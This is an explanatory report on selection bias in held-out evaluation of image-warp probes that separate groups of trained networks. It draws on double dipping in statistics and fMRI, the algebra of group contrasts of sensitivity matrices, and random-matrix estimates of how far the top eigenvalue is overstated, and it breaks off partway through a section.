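# Selection bias in held-out probe evaluation: keeping discovery models, discovery images and test images apart

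## Why probes found in data must be tested on other data

Selection bias is the overstatement that results from measuring an effect on the same data used to select it. It affects experiments that compare two kinds of neural network by their reactions to small changes in an image. Researchers search for changes that affect one kind more than the other and keep the best ones as diagnostic probes. These probes will separate the two kinds on the networks and images used in the search, even if the kinds do not differ. To learn whether the difference is real, researchers have to measure the probes again on networks and images that were not used in the search.

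### Image models and their reactions

An image model is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs, for example, a score for each of ten kinds of object. It computes the output through several layers of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that the correct label scores higher. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. The layer's representation is the mapping from pictures to these lists.

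Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the pictures in random order, so the same recipe run twice produces two different networks. Researchers call each run a seed, after the number that starts the random generator. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* reports significant differences between the representations of networks that vary only in their seed, about as large as those from training on images with different statistics. If researchers compared only one network of each kind, any difference might come from the seeds. They therefore compare model groups, which are sets of trained networks that share the property under study, such as an architecture or a training method.

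Two groups of networks can name objects equally well and still rely on different details of the picture. A common way to compare them is to feed both the same pictures and check whether their activations form similar patterns. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, point out that two representations can align across a whole set of pictures and still shift by different amounts when one picture changes slightly. Suppose a faint sideways bend in a photograph of a horse moves one network's output a good deal and barely moves another's. The first network evidently depends on something that the bend disturbed. Small changes like this show which evidence in the image a model uses, which can matter a great deal if, say, a training method is supposed to make networks harder to fool.

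A probe is a small, specified change to an image that researchers apply to test how strongly a model reacts. They can choose the probe in advance. For example, a researcher who suspects that one architecture handles rotation badly can decide to rotate every image by two degrees before looking at any network, so chance effects of particular seeds can't influence the choice. Researchers can also search for probes by trying a large family of changes and keeping those that separate the groups best. Searching can reveal differences that nobody had thought to look for, but it also allows chance patterns in the data to affect which changes are kept.

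In machine learning, "probe" also refers, probably more commonly, to a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to identify some property of the input, as in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Unlike these activation probes, which leave the input unchanged, an image-change probe alters the input so that researchers can measure the model's response.

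### The luckiest of 32 coins

If you toss 32 fair coins 100 times each, they will average 50 heads, but the one with the most heads will show about 60. Reporting only that coin's result will make it look weighted. If you toss it another 100 times, it will average 50 heads, because the coin is fair and its high count was due to chance.

The ten surplus heads are the selection bias. The coins were fair and the counts were correct, so the surplus comes entirely from choosing the coin for its lucky result and then treating that result as evidence. Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question ("is this coin weighted?") and to answer it. The second 100 tosses are held-out data, meaning data that played no part in the choice.

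Significance tests do not catch the error on their own. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. For a coin chosen before the tossing began, 60 or more heads in 100 tosses has a p-value of about 0.028, below the customary threshold of 0.05. But among 32 fair coins, at least one will reach 60 heads about 60% of the time, so the p-value of 0.028 does not apply to a coin chosen because it landed heads most often.

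Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of statistical methods for questions chosen from data, simulated much the same situation with noisy measurements instead of coins. They took the candidate with the highest measurement and put the textbook 90% confidence interval around it, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. With no real signal among the candidates, the interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated data sets. With a medium signal it did so 78% of the time, and with a strong one 89%. When one candidate is far better than the rest, it has the highest measurement nearly every time, so luck has little effect on the choice. Double dipping therefore does the most damage when the real effect is weak or absent, which is when a researcher most needs the test to work.

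Repeating a study corrects selection bias if the selected analysis is tested on independent data, but not if the whole search is repeated. A second laboratory that tosses its own 32 coins and reports the luckiest will also announce about 60 heads, and the two laboratories will appear to confirm each other. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, works this out for a search over 2,981 candidate analyses, each unbiased when fixed in advance, with 100 observations apiece and a true value of zero. The winning estimate averages 0.354. Its standard deviation across repetitions is 0.033, compared with 0.100 for an analysis fixed beforehand, so the wrong answer looks more reproducible than the right one. The probability that two repetitions pick the same candidate is just 1 in 2,981. Evaluating the selected analysis on an independent sample works because the fluctuations that drove the choice no longer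 enter the result. In the coin example, the second laboratory should toss the coin that the first laboratory selected.

Researchers usually also want to know whether the probes they found do better than some other probes, and a paired comparison helps answer this. Suppose three networks respond to one probe with strengths of 5, 9 and 14, and to another with 4, 8 and 13. The first probe gets a response exactly 1 stronger in every network, but this is easy to miss when comparing averages because the networks differ from each other by much more than 1. A paired comparison uses the difference within each network, which cancels out how strongly that network responds in general. Testing both probes on the same held-out networks is not double dipping, provided that those networks influenced the choice of neither probe.

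### Double dipping in statistics and brain imaging

Statisticians have long known about this problem. Neufeld and her co-authors quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who admitted in 1949 that "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses", though he knew that this undermines confidence in the test. In 1992 the statistician Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Testing only hypotheses fixed beforehand would avoid it. But the same review also quotes John Tukey's 1969 question, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?", which was his objection to giving up exploration.

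The best-known survey of this problem in neuroscience, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), examined all 134 papers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) that five prestigious journals published in 2008. An fMRI scanner records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers commonly select a few of them for closer study. In 57 of the papers (42%), at least one analysis used the same data for selection and for results, in a way that could bias the results. Another 20 (14%) gave too little information to tell. The main claims of the 57 papers could still be right, because they may not have depended on the affected analysis, and the team could not measure how large the distortions were.

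One brain-imaging experiment shows how much selecting voxels and testing a classifier on the same data can distort results. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels that distinguished any two of the experimental conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers put random numbers through the same procedure, the results were equivalent.

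When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original procedure had therefore created a false effect for the task and inflated a real one for the kind of object, and the first set of results could not have shown which effect was real. Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not prevent this because the voxels had been selected using both.

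Machine learning researchers normally avoid judging a classifier by its accuracy on its own training data, because it may have overfitted, meaning that it captured noise as well as signal. A linear classifier gives every voxel a weight and adds up the weighted responses. With 100 voxels and 100 recordings, it can separate two classes perfectly even when the recordings are pure noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues argue that selecting voxels is the same operation with cruder weights, 1 for a voxel the researcher keeps and 0 for one the researcher drops. Selection usually overfits less, but it is easier to overlook because choosing what to study does not feel like training anything.

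Strict selection does not solve the problem either. In a second demonstration, the team simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by searching for voxels with more activity in A than in D, with full statistical correction for the number of places searched. Then they tested whether the selected voxels responded more to A than to B. Because the true difference was zero, a sound test at the 5% level should have reported a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this test reported one in 20 of the 100. The region was real, but at its edges the search had also selected voxels in which noise happened to raise the response to A.

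Reusing data does no harm when the reason for the choice has no statistical connection to the result, as when a researcher picks a region by its anatomy alone, but people are bad at judging whether such a connection exists. For example, picking voxels that respond strongly to A and B together can bias a test of whether A beats B, even though the choice seems neutral. If the experiment contains fewer trials of B, the average for B is noisier, so the chosen voxels tend to be ones whose B readings were high by chance, and the comparison tilts against A. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the researcher and recommend separate data when independence can't be demonstrated. They regard the data that went into the choice as "used up" in arriving at a specific hypothesis to test.

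Few researchers double dip on purpose. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes months in which people alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they can no longer say which came first. *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping* (2026) studies networks that make predictions from brain recordings, where the standard procedure is to derive both the map of connections and the features at each point from the same measurements. It isolates the effect of this reuse by comparing the prediction error with the error from an independently drawn map of the same statistical quality. The difference can be positive or negative, so shared noise does not always make the results look better.

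Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning has affected more than three thousand studies. That figure sometimes comes up in this context but should be kept separate from the count of 57 papers. It covers studies that present existing knowledge as a discovery because they compare it only with a weak alternative. Held-out data would not fix this fault, which is different from mistaking noise for an effect.

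### Two samples: models and images

A brain-imaging study samples both people and the stimuli shown to them. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise researchers to define an analysis on one part of their data and test it on another, and they note that the data can be split by participant or by trial. These two splits support different conclusions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept that new recordings from the same volunteers can confirm an effect in those volunteers, but such recordings cannot show that other people share it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats generalization to new subjects, to new experimental conditions, and to both at once as separate aims, each needing its own inference.

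In a probe study, the trained networks take the place of the volunteers and the images take the place of the conditions. Researchers choose the probes using discovery models and discovery images. They keep back the held-out models and test images to measure what the chosen probes do.

Suppose a team tests a probe on new photographs but keeps the same networks. If each group has only a few seeds, one group may by chance contain several networks that react strongly to a particular kind of stretching, and a search will find that stretch. Those networks will react to it in new photographs too, so the result will replicate even though it is not evidence about the architecture or training method that the groups were meant to represent.

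If a separation survives in new networks tested on the same photographs, it is not an accident of the old seeds, but it may still depend on those photographs. The search may have selected a deformation that works especially well on them, perhaps because many show an animal against a fence, and the groups may differ far less on other photographs of the same animals.

Either kind of reuse can occur before the data are split if any step in choosing the probes uses all the networks or all the photographs, as happened with the odd and even scanner runs. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani guard against both in their architecture comparison. They choose probes using half of the networks and a set of training photographs, then measure those probes using the other half of the networks and separate test photographs.

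## Deriving probes from a contrast between model groups

There are too many small image changes to try them all, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani calculate their probes. They measure how every discovery model responds to a limited family of smooth warps, average the measurements within each group, and find the mixture of warps that the two groups respond to most differently. Their architecture comparison is between ResNet-18, a convolutional network that scans the picture with small filters, and a small vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. Both learned to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes, such as horse and truck.

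### Measuring a representation's sensitivity

Suppose there are K basic warps, each bending the picture differently. A small amount of one warp changes each activation in a layer nearly in proportion to the warp's strength. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these constants of proportionality, with a row for each activation and a column for each warp, so each column gives the layer's response per unit of one warp.

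A list v of K numbers gives the amount of each warp in a mixture. The layer's predicted response to the mixture is Jv, the sum of the columns of J, each multiplied by the amount of its warp. The squared length of Jv (the sum of its squared entries) measures how far the representation moves.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. The first warp changes them by 2 and 0, and the second changes them by 1 and 1, so the squared responses are 4 and 2. An equal mixture uses 0.71 of each warp so that v still has length 1. It changes the activations by 2.12 and 0.71, giving a squared response of 5. The mixture has more effect than either warp alone because both warps change the first activation in the same direction.

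The sensitivity matrix, G, lets us repeat this calculation for any mixture. Its diagonal entries are the squared responses to the single warps. Each off-diagonal entry shows how far the responses to two warps reinforce each other, and is calculated by multiplying the two responses at each activation and adding up the products. In the example, G has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). In general, G = JᵀJ, and the squared response to a mixture v is vᵀGv.

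Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average this single-image matrix over many images of the same class, so vᵀGv becomes the average squared response to v across those images. They do this separately for each class because a bend that disturbs the evidence for a horse may hardly affect the evidence for a truck.

The matrix G has several names. If every activation carries independent random noise of equal strength, G is, up to a constant, the Fisher information, which measures how well an ideal observer could tell the original picture from the changed one. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani call the averaged version of G the projected expected pullback metric. In machine learning theory, this averaged version is called the average gradient outer product, as in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024).

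### Subtracting one group from the other

The contrast, ΔG, is the average of G over group A's discovery models minus its average over group B's. For any mixture v, the number vᵀΔGv is group A's average squared response minus group B's.

The goal is to find the v that makes vᵀΔGv as large as possible. Doubling v would quadruple this number without changing the kind of warp, so only mixtures of length 1 are compared. The best v is an eigenvector of ΔG, a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning. The stretching factor is its eigenvalue. Because ΔG is a symmetric K by K matrix, it has K eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and any v of length 1 is a weighted sum of them. The squared weights add up to 1, and vᵀΔGv is the average of the eigenvalues weighted by these squares. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so vᵀΔGv is largest when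 all the weight is on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

By the same reasoning, the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue minimizes the difference. If that eigenvalue is negative, this is the direction in which group B's response most exceeds group A's. In their main setting, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani use the two eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues and the two with the lowest as probes. By Ky Fan's principle, no other pair of perpendicular directions has a larger total contrast than the top two eigenvectors.

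For example, suppose there are two warps, and group A's average matrix has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 7), while group B's has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 8). The contrast then has the rows (2, 2) and (2, −1). Multiplying it by the mixture (2, 1) gives (6, 3), which is three times the original, so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (−2, 4), so the other eigenvalue is −2. Scaled to length 1, the eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89).

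| Direction | Group A's squared response | Group B's squared response | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warp alone (1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Second warp alone (0, 1) | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Top eigenvector (0.89, 0.45) | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Bottom eigenvector (0.45, −0.89) | 5.2 | 7.2 | −2 |

Both groups respond more to the second of the two basic warps, but it separates them poorly. The top eigenvector is mostly the first warp, with some of the second added. It separates the groups better than the first warp alone because the responses to the two warps reinforce each other in group A, but neither reinforce nor cancel each other in group B. The minus sign in the bottom eigenvector reverses the second warp, so the two responses in group A cancel instead.

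The calculation always returns a top and a bottom direction, even when the two sets of networks are random halves of the same group.

### Total sensitivity and its allocation

The trace of G, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total squared response to the K basic warps. Dividing G by its trace gives a matrix whose diagonal sums to 1. This matrix shows how a network's sensitivity is distributed among the directions, regardless of the total. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani call the average sensitivity per direction "gain" and the normalized matrix "shape".

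The distinction matters because activations have no natural unit. If you double every activation in a layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network's outputs stay the same, but every entry of G quadruples. Such a difference in scale can dominate the contrast. Suppose that group A's matrix in the example were three times as large, with the rows (18, 6) and (6, 21). The contrast would have the rows (14, 6) and (6, 13), and its eigenvalues would be about 19.5 and 7.5, so group A would respond more strongly in every direction. The bottom eigenvector would be the direction where the difference was smallest, and a probe built from it would not favor group B.

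Trace normalization cancels the tripling exactly, since the trace triples too. It also gives the two matrices the same trace, so the eigenvalues of their difference add up to zero. Unless the normalized matrices are identical, at least one eigenvalue is positive and at least one is negative, so each group has a direction in which its share is larger than the other's. However, because shares are relative, if a group becomes more sensitive to one warp, its share for every other warp falls, even though its response to them has not changed.

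*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) uses the same algebra to look for patterns that vary a lot in one data set and little in another. To set the balance between the two, the user multiplies the second matrix by an adjustable weight before subtracting it. With one network in each group, trace normalization amounts to fixing this weight at the ratio of the traces, which is 13/12 in the original example.

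Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani define both normalized and unnormalized contrasts but derive their architecture probes from the unnormalized one. The directions can therefore reflect a difference in total sensitivity as well as in its allocation, and a single discovery model with unusually large activations can dominate its group's average. However, normalizing can discard useful information. In another experiment, they tried to match each of eight layers in a small network to the same layer in a network trained from a different seed. With 768 directions taken from the main patterns of variation in the images, they identified the right layer 93.8% of the time using the full matrices and 78.1% using the trace-normalized ones.

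### Turning directions into warped images

A basic warp is a displacement field, which specifies how far each point of the picture moves horizontally and vertically. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) build such fields from sine waves in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth warp that can be smoothly undone.) Each wave has the form sin(iπa) × sin(jπb), where a and b are the horizontal and vertical positions, both running from 0 to 1, and i and j are whole numbers. The wave is zero along all four edges, so the edges stay fixed while the inside bends. Larger i and j give finer ripples.

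Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani start with a similar bank of 36 sine patterns, which combine six frequencies in one direction with six in the other. Each pattern can displace the picture horizontally or vertically, giving 72 warps.

They then reduce the 72 warps to 64 mixtures of warps. For each picture in a separate pool of training images, they estimate how the pixels change under each warp by bending the picture half a pixel one way and half a pixel the other, then comparing the results. The half pixel is the root-mean-square displacement across the whole picture. They take the 64 leading eigenvectors of the covariance of these pixel changes, which are the mixtures that account for most of the change. These form the learned basis, and K is the number in use. A search with K = 32 uses the first 32, so increasing K adds directions without changing the existing ones.

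This step uses no network, so the basis can't favor warps that happen to separate particular seeds. The basis does depend on the images, and it limits what the search can find. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, searched all possible pixel changes and found that most layers of ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were more sensitive to smooth color changes and shading around edges. A basis of smooth warps contains no such noise, so a search within it would miss that difference.

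Warps are still worth examining because architectures clearly differ in how they handle them. Petrini and colleagues divided networks' squared response to smooth warps by their squared response to random noise that altered the pixels equally. This ratio was about 1 before training and between 0.01 and 0.1 after training for the better architectures. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate on new images. If one group of networks is simply more accurate than the other, a warp probe may therefore pick up that difference.

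When a warp moves a point by a fraction of a pixel, software has to interpolate the new pixel values from the old ones. Petrini and colleagues found that their ratio depended on the interpolation method for displacements far below a pixel, and that this dependence disappeared at around one pixel. The probe study uses half-pixel steps, which are smaller than that, so the interpolation method may affect which directions rank highest.

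The entries of an eigenvector of the contrast are weights on the basis warps. The weighted sum of the basis warps is a single displacement field, which can bend any image, including one not used in the search. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani apply every field at two strengths, 0.5 and 1.0 pixels root-mean-square, and with both signs, so that a bend to the left is matched by an equal bend to the right. The contrast does not favor either sign, because vᵀGv is the same for v and −v.

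### Scoring a network's reaction

The matrix G describes activations inside the network, but the finished probes are judged by their effect on its output. A logit is the raw number that a network assigns to a class. The logit margin is the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds those of the other classes, usually the highest of them. A warp that reduces the margin has damaged the evidence that the network was using.

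For each network m and picture x, the researchers subtract the margin after the warp from the margin before it. They average these drops over all the probes from the positive side of the contrast, at both strengths and with both signs, to get R⁺. The probes from the negative side give R⁻ in the same way. With two probes per side, each average covers eight warped copies of the picture. The probe score is

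s(m, x) = R⁺(m, x) − R⁻(m, x)

Subtracting R⁻ removes any general fragility. A network that loses one unit of margin under every warp gets a score of zero, because the loss appears on both sides. The score still depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits changes none of its decisions but doubles its score, so two groups with the same relative preference for the positive-side probes can still have different scores.

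Suppose a network from group A loses 1.2 units on average under the positive-side probes and 0.4 under the negative-side probes. A network from group B loses 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.8 and −0.4, so the separation is 1.2.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do not write out this last subtraction. They describe averaging the score over held-out images and held-out models, and they call the result image separation. Taken literally, that would average the two groups together, which gives 0.2 in the example and does not compare them. Their formula for a related score, based on distances between networks, does subtract group B's average from group A's. They almost certainly mean the same for the probes, and this report uses "held-out separation" in that sense.

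Because the score averages the drop in margin over both signs of a bend, it keeps only the part of the reaction that is the same in both directions. If a bend to the left lowers the margin by 1.0 and the same bend to the right raises it by 0.4, the average drop is 0.3. If the margin changed exactly in proportion to the bend, the two effects would cancel and the average would be zero. G, however, is built from the proportional part, although squaring removes its sign. A direction with a large contrast in G may not produce a large score, so the held-out measurement also tests whether a difference in internal sensitivity carries over to the networks' decisions.

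### Probes fitted to a single image

The contrast method produces one set of directions for all images in a class. Several earlier methods use the same kind of matrix but repeat the calculation for each image to find a pattern of pixel changes, called a distortion. These methods differ in how many models they compare and in what they maximize.

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) works with one model and one photograph at a time. Its eigen-distortions are the top and bottom eigenvectors of the model's matrix for that photograph, the changes that should be easiest and hardest to notice if people see as the model does. Because every pixel is a separate direction, the matrix is too large to store, so the team repeatedly multiplied random noise by it, which gradually turns the noise into the top eigenvector. With a basis of 32 warps, the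 matrix has only 1,024 entries, so its eigenvectors can be computed directly.

The study then measured how strong each distortion had to be for people to see it in six photographs. A four-layer convolutional network and a model of the early visual pathway predicted human ratings of distorted images about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82 on held-out ratings. But the distortions from the visual-pathway model matched human thresholds far better. This test involved no double dipping, because the models alone determined the distortions and the results came from people.

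*Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the method to compare two models. Its generalized eigen-distortions maximize or minimize the ratio of the models' sensitivities. In the 2 by 2 example, the direction with the highest ratio is (0.95, 0.30), close to the top eigenvector of the contrast. The ratio and the difference can favor different directions when both sides of the comparison barely respond. Squared responses of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, higher than any in the example, but a difference of only 0.01. Maximizing the ratio can therefore select a direction only because the estimate in the denominator is close to zero. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) use a ratio to find directions inside a single model that respond more to changes of meaning than to changes of wording or appearance, and they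 add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. They find the directions using some variants of the inputs and evaluate them on others.

Feather and colleagues extended the approach to any number of models. For each picture, they search for two distortions, u and v, and calculate the ratio of each model's sensitivity to u to its sensitivity to v. The principal distortions are the pair for which the logarithm of this ratio varies most across models. Suppose one network is four times as sensitive to u as to v, and another is a quarter as sensitive to u as to v. The natural logarithms of their ratios are 1.39 and −1.39. Doubling all of one network's sensitivities would change neither value, because the method is designed to disregard total sensitivity.

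| Method | Models that determine the choice | Images that determine the choice | What the choice maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-distortions | One | One | Sensitivity (or minimizes it) |
| Generalized eigen-distortions | Two | One | Ratio of the two models' sensitivities |
| Principal distortions | Any number, without group labels | One | Variance of log sensitivity ratios across models |
| Contrast probes | Discovery models in two labelled groups | All discovery images of a class | Difference between the groups' average squared sensitivities |

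Principal distortions are computed without group labels, so it is more informative when the models separate into groups. Feather and colleagues compared layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with layers of ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in the textured parts of a picture, and ResNet50 to distortions in the smooth parts. The models still separated by architecture when the researchers added versions of both networks trained on pictures with altered textures, but they separated by training method when the added versions were instead trained to resist adversarial attacks.

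A warp fitted to a single image can always separate the models on that image at least as well as a shared direction can. Suppose one image has a contrast of 3 for the first warp and −1 for the second, another has the reverse, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. Choosing the best warp for each image gives an average contrast of 3, while the best shared direction gives 1. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove the general inequality and accept the weaker separation because they want directions that work across a class.

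Directions computed at a single image can also reflect the quirks of a single model. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) fitted deep networks to recordings from neurons in several visual areas of the brain and computed the Fisher information at single images. The results agreed less between different architectures fitted to the same area than between networks of the same architecture fitted to different areas. This is probably because natural images barely constrain how a network responds to unnatural changes, so its architecture determines much of that response. Researchers comparing architectures may want to detect this effect, but it would mislead anyone who took the directions to describe the brain.

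The main practical difference is what researchers can hold out. They can apply a displacement field to a new photograph, which lets them test a contrast probe on new models and new images at once. A principal distortion is specific to the photograph it was computed for, so they can test it only on new models. Feather and colleagues trained three new seeds of each architecture, but they computed new distortions for those six networks instead of applying distortions found on other seeds. The new distortions separated the architectures again, but any repeated search might do that. Their resemblance to the old ones is more persuasive, since chance differences between seeds would be unlikely to keep favoring texture in AlexNet and smooth areas in ResNet50.

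## How selection inflates the apparent difference

The top eigenvalue of the contrast is meant to measure how much more strongly one group of networks responds than the other in the direction where they differ most. If researchers compute it from the same data they used to find the direction, it is too high on average, even when every entry of the contrast matrix is correct on average. This is because the search tends to pick directions in which chance errors add to the difference, and the eigenvalue includes those errors.

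### Two inequalities

Suppose researchers could train any number of networks of both kinds and measure them on any number of images of a class. They would then obtain the true contrast, C. With a few networks and a few hundred images, they get an estimate:

ΔG = C + E

E is a matrix of errors that average to zero over repetitions of the experiment. The probe v is the top eigenvector of ΔG. Its apparent contrast, vᵀΔGv, is the top eigenvalue of ΔG, and its true contrast is vᵀCv.

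The probe's true contrast can't exceed the top eigenvalue of C, because that eigenvalue is the largest true contrast that any direction has.

For the apparent contrast, let u be the top eigenvector of C, the direction the researchers would use if they knew it. The search covers every direction, including u, so in each repetition v has at least as large an apparent contrast as u. The direction u does not depend on the errors, so its apparent contrast averages out to its true contrast, which is the top eigenvalue of C. The apparent contrast of v must average at least that much. With λ standing for the top eigenvalue of a matrix,

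average of vᵀCv ≤ λ(C) ≤ average of λ(ΔG)

For example, suppose two warps have true contrasts of 1 and 0, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. In half the repetitions, the errors add 1 to the first warp's contrast and subtract 1 from the second's. In the other half, they do the reverse.

| Errors | Estimated contrasts | Warp chosen | Apparent contrast | True contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 2 and −1 | First | 2 | 1 |
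| −1 and +1 | 0 and 1 | Second | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 and 0 | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The estimates for both warps are right on average, but the chosen warp's estimated contrast averages 1.5, while its true contrast averages 0.5. The best warp has a true contrast of 1. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, define selection bias as the average gap between the reported and true values of whatever the analyst selected. Here the gap is 1. Half of it arises because the researchers overrate the best warp, and half because they sometimes pick the wrong one.

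If the researchers measure the same probe on new networks and new images, the new errors are independent of the choice of v. They average to zero along v, so the new measurement equals the probe's true contrast, vᵀCv, on average, which is 0.5 in the example. A single measurement may still be too high or too low, but it is no longer biased upward. It tends to fall short of λ(C), so it may understate how far apart the groups are in their best direction, but researchers who want to use the probe need the probe's own contrast anyway.

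The bottom eigenvector has the same problem in the opposite direction, so its eigenvalue comes out too low. The probe score is a difference between the two sides, so computing it on the discovery data would add the two biases together.

In *Estimating Graph Dimension with Cross-validated Eigenvalues*, Chen, Roch and colleagues (2021) trace the bias in the study of social networks to the same cause, which is that the eigenvector was chosen to maximize the eigenvalue. To correct for this, they divide the links of a network at random into two networks, compute the eigenvectors from one, and measure them again on the other. In a simulated network with 128 groups of members, the new measurements showed that eigenvectors beyond about the 60th had no relation to the groups, while the ordinary eigenvalues declined smoothly past that point. The ordinary eigenvalues also overstated the weaker directions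 more than the stronger ones. If a study uses two probes per side, the second will therefore probably lose more on new data than the first.

### The top eigenvalue of pure noise

The inequalities do not give the size of the overstatement. To estimate it, suppose that the groups do not differ, so C is zero and ΔG consists entirely of errors. Suppose also, as a standard idealization, that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with variance s² for each off-diagonal entry and 2s² for each diagonal entry.

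The doubled variance on the diagonal makes the noise equally strong in every direction. For a fixed v of length 1, the diagonal entry for warp i adds 2s²vᵢ⁴ to the variance of vᵀEv. Each pair of different warps i and j adds 4s²vᵢ²vⱼ², because the matrix contains their shared entry twice. These terms sum to 2s²(v₁² + … + v_K²)², which equals 2s² because v has length 1. A direction fixed in advance therefore has an apparent contrast with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1.4s.

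The top eigenvalue behaves very differently. For large matrices it follows a known curve, the Tracy–Widom distribution, and its average is approximately

s × (2√K − 1.21 K^(−1/6))

With K = 32 this gives 10.6 s. Johnstone and Ma (2011), in *Fast approach to the Tracy–Widom law*, prove that with suitably adjusted constants the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/3), so the formula is a reasonable guide even for a matrix this small.

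In a comparison of two identical groups, the best direction will typically show a contrast about 7.5 times the standard deviation of the contrast along a direction fixed in advance. A test that treated the best direction as fixed in advance would give a p-value of about 3 in 100 trillion.

Choosing only among the 32 basis warps would inflate the difference much less. The best of 32 independent, normally distributed measurements is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.9 s here. When the warps are mixed, the search can fit errors in all 528 distinct entries of the matrix, not just the 32 on the diagonal. A researcher would need more than ten trillion independent candidates to get the same 7.5 standard deviations.

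There are infinitely many directions, but the bias stays finite because neighboring directions share nearly all their noise. Biau shows that the bias depends on how many clearly different fluctuations a search can choose from, which cannot be inferred from the number of candidates. In the idealized matrix, the bias grows roughly with the square root of K. The average top eigenvalue of pure noise is about 7 s for K = 16 and about 15 s for K = 64. If a study adds more directions and then reports a larger contrast on the discovery data, the increase may come from the wider search alone.

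Real errors are probably larger in directions to which the networks respond strongly. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, selection adds less bias than one would expect from K. Errors can also be common to all directions. For example, a network with unusually large activations raises its group's response to every warp, and choosing among the warps can't amplify that shared error. In Biau's calculation for candidates with equally correlated errors, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias by about 30%. The figure of 10.6 s therefore applies to one kind of noise, and researchers can't simply subtract it from their own result.

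### The overstatement when the groups do differ

Suppose the groups differ in one direction, with a true contrast of θ, and the errors are as before. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, show that the top eigenvector of a large matrix depends on whether θ exceeds a threshold. For this kind of noise, the threshold is s√K, or 5.7 s with 32 directions. If θ is below it, the top eigenvector is essentially unrelated to the true direction, and the top eigenvalue is the same as for pure noise. If θ is above it, the top eigenvector points partly in the true direction.

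In that case their formulas reduce to θ + Ks²/θ for the apparent contrast and θ − Ks²/θ for the true contrast of the chosen probe. The table gives values for K = 32, in units of s.

| True contrast in the best direction | Apparent contrast of the probe | True contrast of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 32 | 33 | 31 |

These are limits for large matrices, which is why pure noise gives 11.3 here and not 10.6.

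The apparent contrast barely changes over the first three rows. When the real difference is 4, the search returns a direction unrelated to it, so a fair retest will find nothing even though the groups differ. With a real difference of 8, the probe looks three times as strong as it is. At 32, the apparent and true contrasts are within about 6% of each other. Double dipping distorts strong effects little, as Neufeld and her co-authors found in their simulation, but researchers can't tell from the apparent contrast alone which row describes their data.

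A weak result on new data can therefore mean either that the groups hardly differ or that they differ in a direction the discovery data were too noisy to reveal. Using more discovery models would lower s and therefore the threshold.

### Errors from networks and errors from images

In a probe study, the error E in each direction is the sum of a model part, from using only a few seeds, and an image part, from using only a few hundred images. Retesting a probe on new images with the same networks replaces only the image part.

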